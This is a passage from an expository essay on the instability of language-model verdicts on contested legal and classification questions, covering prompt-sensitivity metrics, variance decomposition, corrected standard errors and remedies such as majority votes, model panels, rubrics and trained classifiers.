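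However, the successful prompt gives little support to Newsom's analogy. With that prompt, the model estimated how people disagree, so the information was in each answer and not in the variation among answers. The first prompt failed, and it was the one where the variation itself served as the estimate. A model may well be able to report that people are divided about wheelchairs and still answer "yes" almost every time.

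The test is also less demanding than it appears, because it compares the two sets of 25 percentages as a whole and ignores which object each percentage belongs to. A model could give crutches 97% and trucks 5%, shuffle the other percentages among the remaining objects, and still get a perfect score. The object-by-object comparison is better evidence, and it showed a good match only for the likelier vehicles. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two distributions are the same.

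The survey is probably less precise than its size suggests. Tobia randomly assigned its 2,835 participants to different versions of the task, and only about 73 seem to have answered this one, since each of the 25 percentages equals a whole number of people out of 73. The margin of error for an object near 50%, such as the wheelchair, would then be about 11 percentage points either way.

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, reports an even closer match with the same survey. He gave GPT-4o realistic demographic profiles to simulate the 2,835 participants, and the same type of test found no significant difference (p = 0.915). This imitates a public better than repeated runs of one prompt do, because the simulated people differ from one another. But the variation then depends on the profiles the researcher writes, and this test also ignores the pairing of objects.

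Both studies also used one of the most discussed examples in legal theory. Engel and McAdams found 2,602 law journal articles that mention "vehicle" and "park" in the same sentence. Models trained on such articles may have seen arguments about the bicycle and even Tobia's results, so a match between their answers and people's is weaker evidence that they would match people on a question nobody has surveyed.

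Choosing a prompt is also a problem. Engel and McAdams describe their three unsuccessful prompts as logical and plausible, and they could tell which prompt worked only because they already had the survey. A judge interpreting a new word would have no survey to check against, and trying all four prompts would produce four different pictures of the public. Pruss and Allen (2025) similarly argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a language model to infer ordinary meaning involves discretionary choices, although proponents hope that models will reduce the role of judges' subjective choices.

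### Similar averages with less disagreement

Newer work suggests that models can give typical answers without reproducing the range of human ones. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. On 19 questions they were significantly higher or lower than people's, though the difference was extreme on only four. On one of those four, about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in 94% of comparisons.

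Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is more optimistic. He repeated three published experiments on lay judgment, using language models in place of people, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced several patterns that run counter to legal textbooks. Like people, they gave more weight to social conformity than to costs and benefits when judging negligence, and they considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair. These findings concern which factors push judgments up or down. A model can get those right and still answer far more unanimously than people do on any single case, as GPT-3.5 did about bicycles.

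Greater stability may widen the gap between a model's answers and people's. GPT-5 with reasoning was steadier on the insurance questions but still didn't match people well. If the public splits 60/40 and a model answers "yes" every time, its answers don't show the disagreement.

### What would count as evidence

*Generative Gap Filling* argues that because a model's uncertainty can be measured, legal users can decide when to rely on it. That works only if the model is uncertain about the same cases people are.

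A study could test this with a few hundred new disputed cases, written after the models' training ended so that the models could not have learned the answers from published surveys. About 100 people would judge each case, for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and some of them would judge it again weeks later. The models would answer each case many times, under several equivalent wordings and with the options in both orders.

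The most informative test would compare cases where a model and the public favour the same verdict. If the model's variation mirrors public disagreement, the public should be more divided on cases where 60% of the model's runs are "yes" than on cases where 95% are. A correlation among these cases could not arise merely because the model favours the same verdict as the public. It would support the weaker claim that an unstable verdict indicates a disputed case.

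The stronger claim, that a 60/40 split in the runs means a 60/40 split in the public, would also require the percentages to match case by case. The temperature would have to be chosen before anyone saw the human answers, since some temperature will always bring the average close. The match would also have to hold when the wording changed, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama it did not.

The repeated human judgments would be a benchmark for both claims. If asking one person twice predicts public disagreement better than running a model a hundred times does, the model's variation adds little to what a small survey could show.

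## Measuring how stable a verdict is

Suppose someone wants to know how stable a model's verdict is on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. They write ten equivalent wordings of the question and run each one 20 times, in a new chat each time. The model answers "yes" 90% of the time with five of the wordings and 30% of the time with the other five, for a total of 120 "yes" answers out of 200. These percentages are invented and, for simplicity, taken to be the true rates, so further runs would not change them.

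A report on this test could give a majority share of 60%, a flip rate of 50% or an entropy of 0.97. All three figures are correct, but none shows that half the wordings favor "yes" and half favor "no".

### Simple measures

The majority share is easy to understand, but it can't show where the disagreement comes from. The table compares the test with one in which every wording gets "yes" 60% of the time.

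| Measure | Five wordings at 90%, five at 30% | All ten wordings at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share of all answers | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Flip rate, same wording run twice | 30% | 48% |
| Flip rate, two different wordings | 50% | 48% |
| Wordings that mostly get "no" | 5 | 0 |

When all ten wordings are at 60%, the wording makes no difference and all the variation is sampling variance. In the original test, the wording matters a great deal.

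The flip rate is the chance that two answers differ. To detect prompt sensitivity, the flip rate between wordings must be compared with the flip rate for one wording run twice. The rate between wordings is about 50% in both tests, but changing the wording adds 20 percentage points in the original test and nothing in the other, so only the original test shows prompt sensitivity.

Unanimity is a cruder measure, because a single different answer breaks it. It also becomes harder to reach as the number of runs grows. A model that answers "yes" 95% of the time will give unanimous answers in 77% of five-run tests but in fewer than 1% of 100-run tests, so unanimity rates from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

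Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the possible verdicts. For a two-way question in which a share p of the answers is "yes", it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 for a unanimous verdict and 1 for an even split. Entropy also works with three or more verdicts, which helps if "it depends" counts as an answer. But it changes little near an even split. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88, which sounds close to complete disorder even though seven answers in ten agree.

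### Published sensitivity scores

In *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024), Errica, Siracusano and colleagues used entropy to score prompt sensitivity. They average a model's answers over many rewordings of a prompt, take the entropy of the result and divide it by its maximum, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Their experiments used 30 versions of each task description, written mostly by language models, with the temperature set to zero.

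The score can be computed without correct answers, so it suits contested questions, and it can show which cases are borderline for a model. In one task, a Llama 3 model sorted questions by the type of answer they ask for, and the ten most sensitive questions all asked for a date, such as when the Hindenburg crashed. At an ordinary temperature, however, the score would mix prompt sensitivity with sampling variance. It would be 0.97 for both tests in the table.

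Errica and colleagues also propose a consistency score, which compares how a model's answers vary for two cases in the same category. Using it requires knowing which cases are in the same category, which is what people dispute in a contested classification question.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare wordings in pairs. For one question with n wordings, their score is

S = sum of |Y_i − Y_j| over all pairs / [n(n − 1)/2]

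where Y is 1 if the answer to a wording is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This seems to rule out questions with no agreed answer. On a two-way question, though, swapping which verdict counts as correct changes every Y but leaves every difference the same. The score is then simply the flip rate between wordings, and nobody needs to know the right answer. With three or more options this no longer works, because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as no change.

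Zhuo and colleagues designed the score to detect flips on individual questions that a model's average accuracy conceals. But they average the score over a whole dataset, which hides how the flips are distributed across questions. With the 12 wordings per question they used, an average of about 0.11 could mean that two-thirds of the questions have one dissenting wording, or that a fifth of the questions split six to six and the rest are stable. The difference matters to a user with a single question. The score also depends on the task. One Qwen model was robust on common-sense questions but the most sensitive of the eight models on mathematics.

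*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) scores prompt sensitivity by comparing how combinations of input words influence a model's output under two prompt templates, and applies this method to 50 open-weight models. The score can detect a change in how a model processes a question even when the change is too small to flip the answer. The templates differ only in details such as letter case and separators, so the results are more about formatting than phrasing.

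### Agreement across many questions

Krippendorff's alpha, introduced earlier as a measure of agreement between runs, compares the disagreement in a set of answers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected figure comes from shuffling all the answers among all the questions. With only one question, shuffling changes nothing, so the observed and expected figures are identical and alpha is 0, whether the answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. If the answers are unanimous, both figures are 0 and alpha is undefined. Alpha can therefore describe a model's stability on a set of disputes, but not on the trampoline question alone.

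Alpha also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two wordings give the same verdict on 90% of a large set of questions. Alpha is about 0.8 if "yes" and "no" are equally common, but about −0.05 if 95% of the answers are "yes". A person with one question faces the same 10% flip rate in both cases. The low alpha still shows that the two wordings never both produce a "no" on the same question.

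Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, calculated alpha twice, once across 30 runs of the same prompt and once across ten rewordings. They tested GPT-3.5 on 12 labeling tasks. For most tasks, the labels were highly repeatable with a fixed prompt. But for seven tasks, including labeling the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump in tweets, agreement fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely under fairly mild rewording.

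Low alpha can have more than one cause. When the task was to label the issue that survey respondents considered most important, agreement between wordings was erratic until Barrie and colleagues removed replies in the wrong format, and then it improved sharply. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of scoring problem in accuracy tests. Removing misformatted replies hardly helped when the model had to guess how people had voted from short profiles that omitted their politics, because the profiles contained too little information.

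Correcting for chance agreement can reverse which kind of task looks more stable. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models reworded instructions for judging text. Judgments were identical across the rewordings 32% of the time on yes-or-no tasks and 14% of the time on rating-scale tasks. Because judgments are more likely to match by chance when there are only two options, the paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this. By that measure, agreement was lower on the yes-or-no tasks (0.21) than on the rating-scale tasks (0.28).

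Different coefficients can also give different values for the same data. Subasic and colleagues had ten freelancers rate 650 items using the reworded instructions. The freelancers' agreement was 0.80 by Fleiss' kappa, 0.71 by average pairwise Cohen's kappa, and 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha. A comparison between people and models has to use the same coefficient for both.

A test of rewording also needs a baseline of repeated runs with an identical prompt at the same temperature. In the same study, five runs of a fixed prompt had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near zero but only 0.39 at 0.7. Rewording the prompts at the near-zero temperature lowered kappa to 0.24 in the overall summary, or 0.40 in the breakdown by model and task. Without a baseline, someone rewording the prompts at 0.7 could have blamed the wording for a loss of agreement that sampling alone can cause.

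Agreement between models can vary from one round of answers to the next. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) asked three models to pick the best of five responses to each question, and repeated this 100 times. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across rounds, although half the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty recommend McDonald's omega instead, which estimates how much of the variation in repeated judgments reflects a stable underlying judgment.

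Omega has its own drawback, which is that it measures the reliability of all the repeats combined and so rises as repeats are added. If single runs have a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 100 equally reliable runs has an omega of about 0.92. A high omega is a reason to trust that average, but a single run could still be little better than noise.

### Splitting the variance

The formula that divided disagreement into a part within people and a part between them also works for wordings. Let p be the share of "yes" answers for one wording and m the mean of these shares. Then

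m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

In the trampoline test, the total variance on the left is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Within a wording, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.09 for wordings at 90% and 0.21 for wordings at 30%, which averages 0.15. Each wording's share is 0.3 from the mean, so the variance between wordings is 0.3² = 0.09. Sampling therefore accounts for 62.5% of the total variance and wording for 37.5%. Doubling the average variance within wordings gives the 30% flip rate when a single wording is run twice.

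This split of the variance applies only at the temperature used in the test. If the verdict is a single token and the temperature drops to zero, five wordings will always get "yes" and five will always get "no". The mean becomes 0.5 and the total variance becomes 0.25, all of it from differences between wordings.

Separating the two parts requires at least two runs of each wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar formula to divide the variance in right and wrong answers between question difficulty and altered prompts. Altered prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so it describes these shares as upper limits that may include some sampling variance. A test of the trampoline question with one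 run per wording would attribute the whole 0.24 to wording, although wording accounts for only 0.09.

Even with 20 runs per wording, some of the apparent difference between wordings is noise. If all ten wordings had a true share of 60%, their observed shares would still have a variance of about 0.012. An observed variance of 0.09 is far above that, but one of 0.02 would be weak evidence that the wording matters.

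How much variance comes from the prompt also depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas it produced. Repeated runs accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. No general figure exists for the prompt's share, so researchers testing contested verdicts have to estimate it for those verdicts.

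### Why 200 answers are not 200 independent observations

The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage assumes that the answers are independent. For 200 answers with 60% "yes", it gives √(0.24/200) = 0.035 and a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.67. That would exclude an even split, so the tester could conclude that the model tends to answer "yes" more often than "no".

The conclusion is wrong, because a wording shifts the margin in the same way for all 20 of its answers. After 18 "yes" answers, two more runs add little information about how the model would respond to other wordings. The test sampled only ten wordings, and if six of them had been the kind that gets 30% "yes" answers, the overall result would have been 54%.

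For W wordings with R runs each, the correct formula is

standard error = √(variance between wordings / W + variance within wordings / (W × R))

With ten wordings and 20 runs of each, the standard error is √(0.09/10 + 0.15/200), or about 0.099. The approximate 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.79, which includes an even split. The 200 answers give about as much precision as 25 independent ones. This interval is slightly too narrow, because ten wordings give only a rough estimate of the variance between them. The standard correction for such a small sample widens it to about 0.37 to 0.83.

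More runs barely help, as the next table shows. It assumes that any additional wordings come from the same mixture as the original ten.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.099 | 0.41–0.79 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.095 | 0.41–0.79 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.055 | 0.49–0.71 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.041 | 0.52–0.68 |
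| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.53–0.67 |

Collecting ten times as many runs leaves the interval unchanged to two decimal places, but spreading the original 200 answers over 100 wordings more than halves it. With 200 wordings and one run of each, the usual formula is correct because every answer has its own wording. But that design can't separate sampling variance from prompt sensitivity, so 100 wordings with two runs each is a better way to collect 200 answers. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times under the same conditions. This kind of design gives a precise estimate for one prompt but doesn't measure how much answers vary between wordings.

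The same error is common in evaluations of AI systems. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in tests of safety and political ideology. In the trampoline test, the difference is 65%. Messing also simulated collecting more data from one model judge using one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons between chatbots, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that judge and prompt.

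Some of Messing's other results show only a small effect of wording, but they are a poor guide to a single question because they concern averages over many items, in which opposite shifts largely cancel out. In the safety test, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, everything involving the prompt accounted for 2.7%. The finding about judge models also applies to single questions, because testing many wordings on one model cannot show what another would answer.

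The correct standard error also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If a company will only use these ten wordings, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the standard error is √(0.15/200), or 0.027. If the ten are a sample of all the ways someone might ask, the larger figure of 0.099 applies. The usual figure of 0.035 is wrong for both purposes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents.

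### What twenty unanimous answers can miss

A short test can miss a rare dissenting verdict. If 5% of independent draws dissent, the chance that 20 draws are unanimous is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The 20-call design that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used on split appeals would classify more than a third of such questions as stable. At that dissent rate, a tester needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissent. Twenty unanimous answers are compatible with a true dissent rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

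Resampling existing answers can't reveal variation that the original sample missed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which studies how to estimate very rare failures, saves money by resampling answers it has already collected instead of generating new ones. This is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary, but if all 20 original answers are "yes", every resample will be unanimous too, and the method will wrongly estimate zero variation.

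Repeating one wording also can't show whether other wordings would change the verdict. Suppose one wording in 20 always reverses the verdict and the rest never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and runs it 20 times will always get a unanimous result, and in 5% of tests it will be the reversed verdict. Running 20 randomly chosen wordings once each would produce at least one reversed verdict 64% of the time.

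Recommendations for how many runs to use mostly come from tasks with many clear cases. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and the study recommends at least three runs for 95% reliability. But on a contested question where a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, a single run matches the majority answer 60% of the time, and the majority vote of three runs matches it only 65% of the time.

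*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns after about 20 to 50 runs of a prompt, but that is too few for a borderline case. If 60% of 50 independent answers are "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the model's rate of "yes" answers is 0.46 to 0.74, which includes an even split. Excluding an even split at the same 60% takes about 93 answers, and each must come from a different wording of the question if the conclusion is meant to cover more than one wording.

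### Which wordings to test

All these calculations assume that the tester has sampled wordings from some population, but nobody has established what that population should be. Errica and colleagues formally define their score as an average over all prompts equivalent to the original, weighted by how likely each one is, but they acknowledge that those likelihoods are unknown.

The majority verdict can depend on how much weight each wording gets. The trampoline test gave equal weight to the wordings that get "yes" 90% of the time and those that get it 30% of the time. If 80% of real users phrase the question in the first way, the overall share of "yes" answers is 78%. If only 20% do, it is 42%, and the majority verdict becomes "no". The confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, and more data from the same list of wordings can't reduce it. The nine insurance questions also had equal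 weights, although few users would type the double negative.

One odd prompt can greatly change the estimate of how much the prompt matters. Messing wrote five prompts for the exam questions and excluded one because it omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the replies. If he had kept it and counted those replies as wrong, the share of variance involving the prompt would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. His reason for excluding it was sound, but on a contested question two careful testers could disagree about which wordings to exclude.

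Excluding wordings because of their results is riskier. *Introducing HALC* (2025) ran 100 prompt versions 50 times each, but drew them only from prompts that were at least 70% accurate. It also found that more accurate prompts varied less, so the selection probably removed some of the least stable ones. A contested question has no agreed answer to measure accuracy against, so a tester who dropped wordings that gave a "wrong" verdict would be close to prompt shopping.

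Language models write most of the prompt wordings in these tests. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions about literature and language, one small Qwen model wrote 2,128 of the 2,131 versions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to paraphrase its prompts until each task had at least five, and the paraphrases were then checked by hand. Zhuo and colleagues wrote all 12 prompts for each of their main tests themselves, in four styles that included role-play and emotional appeals.

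Machine-written paraphrases may be too easy a test of stability. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase by GPT-4o lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope better with paraphrases in general, or that GPT-4o made the questions easier by standardizing the language. If the second explanation is right, a test built on machine paraphrases will make verdicts look more stable than they are for people who type quickly and don't proofread.

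Paraphrasing software can also produce more varied wordings, at the risk of changing the question. Barrie and colleagues raised the temperature of their paraphrasing program in steps and treated the mild rewordings as the real test. If agreement falls only when the prompts become garbled, the original prompt is probably sound. They also argue that automatic paraphrasing leaves a researcher less freedom to select favorable wordings, though the researcher still chooses the program and its settings.

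Software that scores similarity of meaning is little help in choosing rewordings. Subasic and colleagues used a program that gave their rewordings an average score of 0.93 out of 1, but the scores did not predict whether two prompts would produce the same judgments (r = −0.11). Human raters gave the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 for describing the same task, so some rewordings may have changed the meaning.

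The right population probably depends on who will ask. For a public chatbot, it would be the questions ordinary users type, mistakes included. In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to look for a favorable wording, so the extremes matter more than the average. A tester could show people photographs of the trampoline job and ask them to write the question. That would produce realistic wordings, but one person might mention the retaining walls while another mentioned only the trampoline. The tester would then have to decide whether they had asked the same question.

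## What reduces instability and what it leaves unsolved

### Repeated runs and a majority vote

The simplest remedy for an unstable verdict is to ask the same question many times, in a new chat each time, and report whichever verdict comes up most often. Suppose a model calls the trampoline job landscaping in 60% of independent draws. With an odd number of draws n, the chance that "yes" wins the vote is

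P("yes" wins) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k)

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k draws out of n. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a question that is almost a tie.

| Draws per vote | "Yes" wins at 60% | Two votes disagree at 60% | "Yes" wins at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 51% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 53% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% | 58% |
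| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 74% |

If a model answers "yes" on 60% of draws, a majority vote of 101 draws gives "yes" about 98% of the time, so the reported verdict is stable. But a user who sees only the winner can't tell this question from one where every draw was "yes". Reporting the count, such as 61 to 40, would show the split without any extra draws. The vote takes 101 times as much computation as a single draw, and if the model answered "yes" only 51% of the time, it would take about 10,500 draws to reach the same 98%.

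Voting also makes the effect of wording more abrupt, much as lowering the temperature does. Suppose a synonym reduces the rate of "yes" from 60% to 40%. Single answers to the two wordings differ 52% of the time, barely more often than two answers to the same wording. Majority votes over 101 answers to each wording differ 96% of the time.

A vote can't remove a bias that every draw shares. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that adding judges to a court should improve its performance, given reasonable assumptions about how well each judge is likely to do. Voting among a model's answers depends on a similar assumption. If 70% of draws are "covered" in a case where ordinary speakers would say "not covered", a single draw is wrong 70% of the time and a majority vote of 101 draws is wrong almost every time. On the split appeals, where Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis on either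 side, a vote would show only which argument the model produces more often.

Tests on subjective labels show both the benefit and the limit of voting across repeated runs. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label distorted patterns of thinking in texts, with five runs per text. At least 84% of texts had a label that appeared in four or more runs. But a text could have several labels, and overall agreement between runs was more modest, with a kappa between 0.52 and 0.78. Voting would keep the recurring labels and drop the rest. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice with an alpha of 0.99, so voting could have changed very little. Yet the model's agreement with crowd workers was notably lower than its agreement with a GPT model. The researchers suspect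 that the crowd's labels were noisy, which may be right, but more runs of the same model could not confirm it.

### Averaging over wordings and orders

Voting across several wordings of a prompt reduces the variation caused by wording, which repeating one prompt does not. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 equivalent prompts that asked a model to sort questions by the type of answer they seek. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Two single prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average, while two ten-prompt votes agreed about 95% of the time. Voting raised average accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost.

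The gain in agreement is probably somewhat overstated. If Liu picked each group of ten at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups would share five prompts on average, which would make their votes more likely to agree. One person wrote all 20 prompts, so they may also vary less than prompts from different users would.

The mix of wordings matters as much as the number of wordings. If a model always answered "yes" or "A" to the nine insurance questions, the vote in every scenario would be five to four that John is covered, and this habit would look like a view about insurance. If those answers meant "covered" in exactly half of the wordings, the vote would tie and reveal the habit.

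Balancing the order of the options works in the same way. According to Columbia Business School, Olivier Toubia and colleagues almost entirely eliminated order bias in experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 by combining answers to differently worded prompts. When a service returns log-probabilities, averaging the margins between the options works better than counting verdicts.

Some biases survive rewording and reordering. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested whether models flag acceptable content too often or miss harmful content. On its ethics benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 100% of the acceptable items with the original prompt, 93% with a paraphrase and 42% with the option letters swapped. The errors leaned towards flagging under all three prompts, so a vote among them would lean the same way. Gemma 2 mostly flagged too much under the original prompt and the paraphrase,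 but after the letter swap it missed 46% of the items it should have flagged. Whether a vote among Gemma's answers flagged too much or too little could therefore depend on how many prompts of each kind it included.

### Panels of models

A panel uses answers from several models instead of repeated runs of one. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared panels with crowd workers on harmful posts about US elections. A vote among three models generally agreed with the workers' majority better than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families. Five models did slightly worse than three, and satire remained difficult.

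Adding weak members could explain a drop like that. Suppose three models each match the workers' majority 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their vote matches it about 90% of the time. Adding two models that match it only 55% of the time lowers the figure to about 85%. In practice, models share some of their mistakes, so even a good panel helps less than this.

A panel of three models can cost less than three times as much as one model. *CLEV* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) calls two models first and consults a third only if they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, this always gives the same verdict as asking all three, because a third model can't outvote two that agree. If the first two disagree on 20% of cases, the panel averages 2.2 calls per case. But when the first two agree, the user doesn't learn whether the third would have dissented, and on a contested question that may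 be worth more than the saving.

Correcting a bias that the whole panel shares requires information from outside the panel. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a small number of human labels to bring six model judges closer to human annotators. This makes sense for someone with thousands of similar items, but in a single dispute about a trampoline, the people supplying the labels could decide the question themselves.

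### Definitions and worked examples

A fuller definition in the prompt, often called a rubric or codebook, can produce large gains in agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) revised the instructions for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They defined the category more clearly, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

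The three coders were the researchers themselves, who relabelled the same texts using instructions they had written. Some of their gain may come from having thought about the category together. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the new rules helped.

A rubric can make answers more stable by settling the disputed point in advance. A model will probably answer "yes" about the trampoline on nearly every run if the prompt defines landscaping broadly, and "no" if the prompt defines it narrowly. Either way, the person who wrote the definition has decided the question, and the model has only checked Snell's pit and retaining walls against that definition.

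*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers told every model to follow the same interpretive strategy, such as reading the rule narrowly for its text or broadly for its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement compared with giving no strategy. But the choice of strategy also changed verdicts for the same rule and conversation, so anyone who can pick the strategy after seeing the results can use it for prompt shopping.

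Whether a rubric is acceptable depends on who writes it and when. The US Sentencing Commission had the authority to replace "physically restrained" with a clearer rule. A social media company can define hate speech for its own moderators, and an insurer can define landscaping in next year's policies. But an insurer that supplies the definition after a claim arrives is choosing the outcome, even if the model then applies that definition consistently.

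Worked examples raise the same problem less visibly. Pecher and colleagues gave small models two examples per category and found this the most reliable remedy for sensitivity to wording, with instruction-tuned models improving most. Calibration, which was nearly as reliable, measures how far a model favours one label when the case is blank, then corrects for that preference. If the margin for "yes" is 1.0 with no case and 1.2 for the trampoline, the corrected margin is 0.2. For one Llama model, calibration ranged from 1.5 points better than worked examples on film reviews to 8 points worse on news topics, and combining the two added little. A third method, which pads the prompt with many empty tokens, often reduced accuracy sharply, sometimes to below chance.

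Film reviews and news topics mostly have labels that people accept, but labelling a borderline example of landscaping, such as a patio or a koi pond, already decides a contested case, and the choice of examples can move the boundary. Examples also don't always bring models closer to human judgments. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets and found that worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and paraphrased prompts did not systematically improve the results. On one set of chatbot conversations labelled for safety, GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was −0.24, worse than chance. The models date from 2024, and that set would be a hard target for any model because individual people agreed only weakly with the combined human verdict (0.27).

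### Asking for a degree

A user can also ask how well a category fits, or what share of people would apply it, instead of asking for "yes" or "no". A small shift in the margin between "yes" and "no" would then move the answer a little instead of reversing it. Liu had models rate the truth of political claims on a six-step scale. Agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 46% to 71% when he required identical ratings, but varied by only about three percentage points when he gave partial credit for nearby ones.

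These were the same answers scored in two ways, so the gain came from how the scoring treated a near miss. For a reader who wants an estimate of degree, a near miss is a small error. But an insurer has to pay or refuse, so it must use a cutoff to turn the estimate into a decision. A cutoff of 50 brings the instability back for any case whose estimates vary between 45 and 55.

Liu also describes the models on this task as stubbornly consistent, reaching the same wrong answer whatever the prompt. The figures only partly support this. Accuracy was about 30%, but different prompts produced the same answer on only 46% to 71% of items. The main thing that stayed steady was the overall rate of agreement.

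A stable estimate still needs to be checked against human judgments. Bavaresco and colleagues report average scores for GPT-4o of 0.50 on graded judgments and 0.28 on categorical ones. These scores don't show that models grade better than they classify, because the first is a rank correlation and the second is kappa. A model that rated every case 20 points too high would keep a perfect rank correlation, but its yes-or-no verdicts could be wrong for every case near the cutoff. Engel and McAdams estimated public opinion best with a scale of seven phrases, and they needed an existing survey to determine which scale worked best.

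### A trained classifier

A classifier learns from labelled cases to assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It doesn't need to write an explanation, so no early choice of words can affect its answer. With fixed settings, it gives the same output for the same input, apart from any rounding noise. The people who label the training cases decide where one category ends and another begins, much as whoever writes a rubric does.

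In their reply to Choi, Kieffaber et al. report that their classifier, Arbitrus, showed "perfect consistency across all prompt variants". SMU Law Review Forum (2025) lists four authors for the reply, including Kimo Gandall and Kenny McLaren, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which sells Arbitrus. Their business depends on buyers believing that the product is consistent. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, an earlier article by Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), mentions a patent application and quotes a flat price of $10,000 for disputes that it says would otherwise cost $100,000.

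Perfect consistency is also weaker evidence than it appears. The reply's abstract gives neither the number of variants nor any measure of whether the verdicts were right. If 100 randomly chosen paraphrases all get the same verdict, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 2,000, as in Choi's test, the limit would be 0.15%. In the earlier test of Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes, the builders graded the results themselves and counted no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. Those figures measure the quality of the opinions but give little indication of whether rewording a dispute would change its outcome. In a Law360 interview, *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders also said that Arbitrus would decide a much higher percentage of cases accurately than human arbitrators, which would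 be difficult to establish for disputes without an agreed answer.

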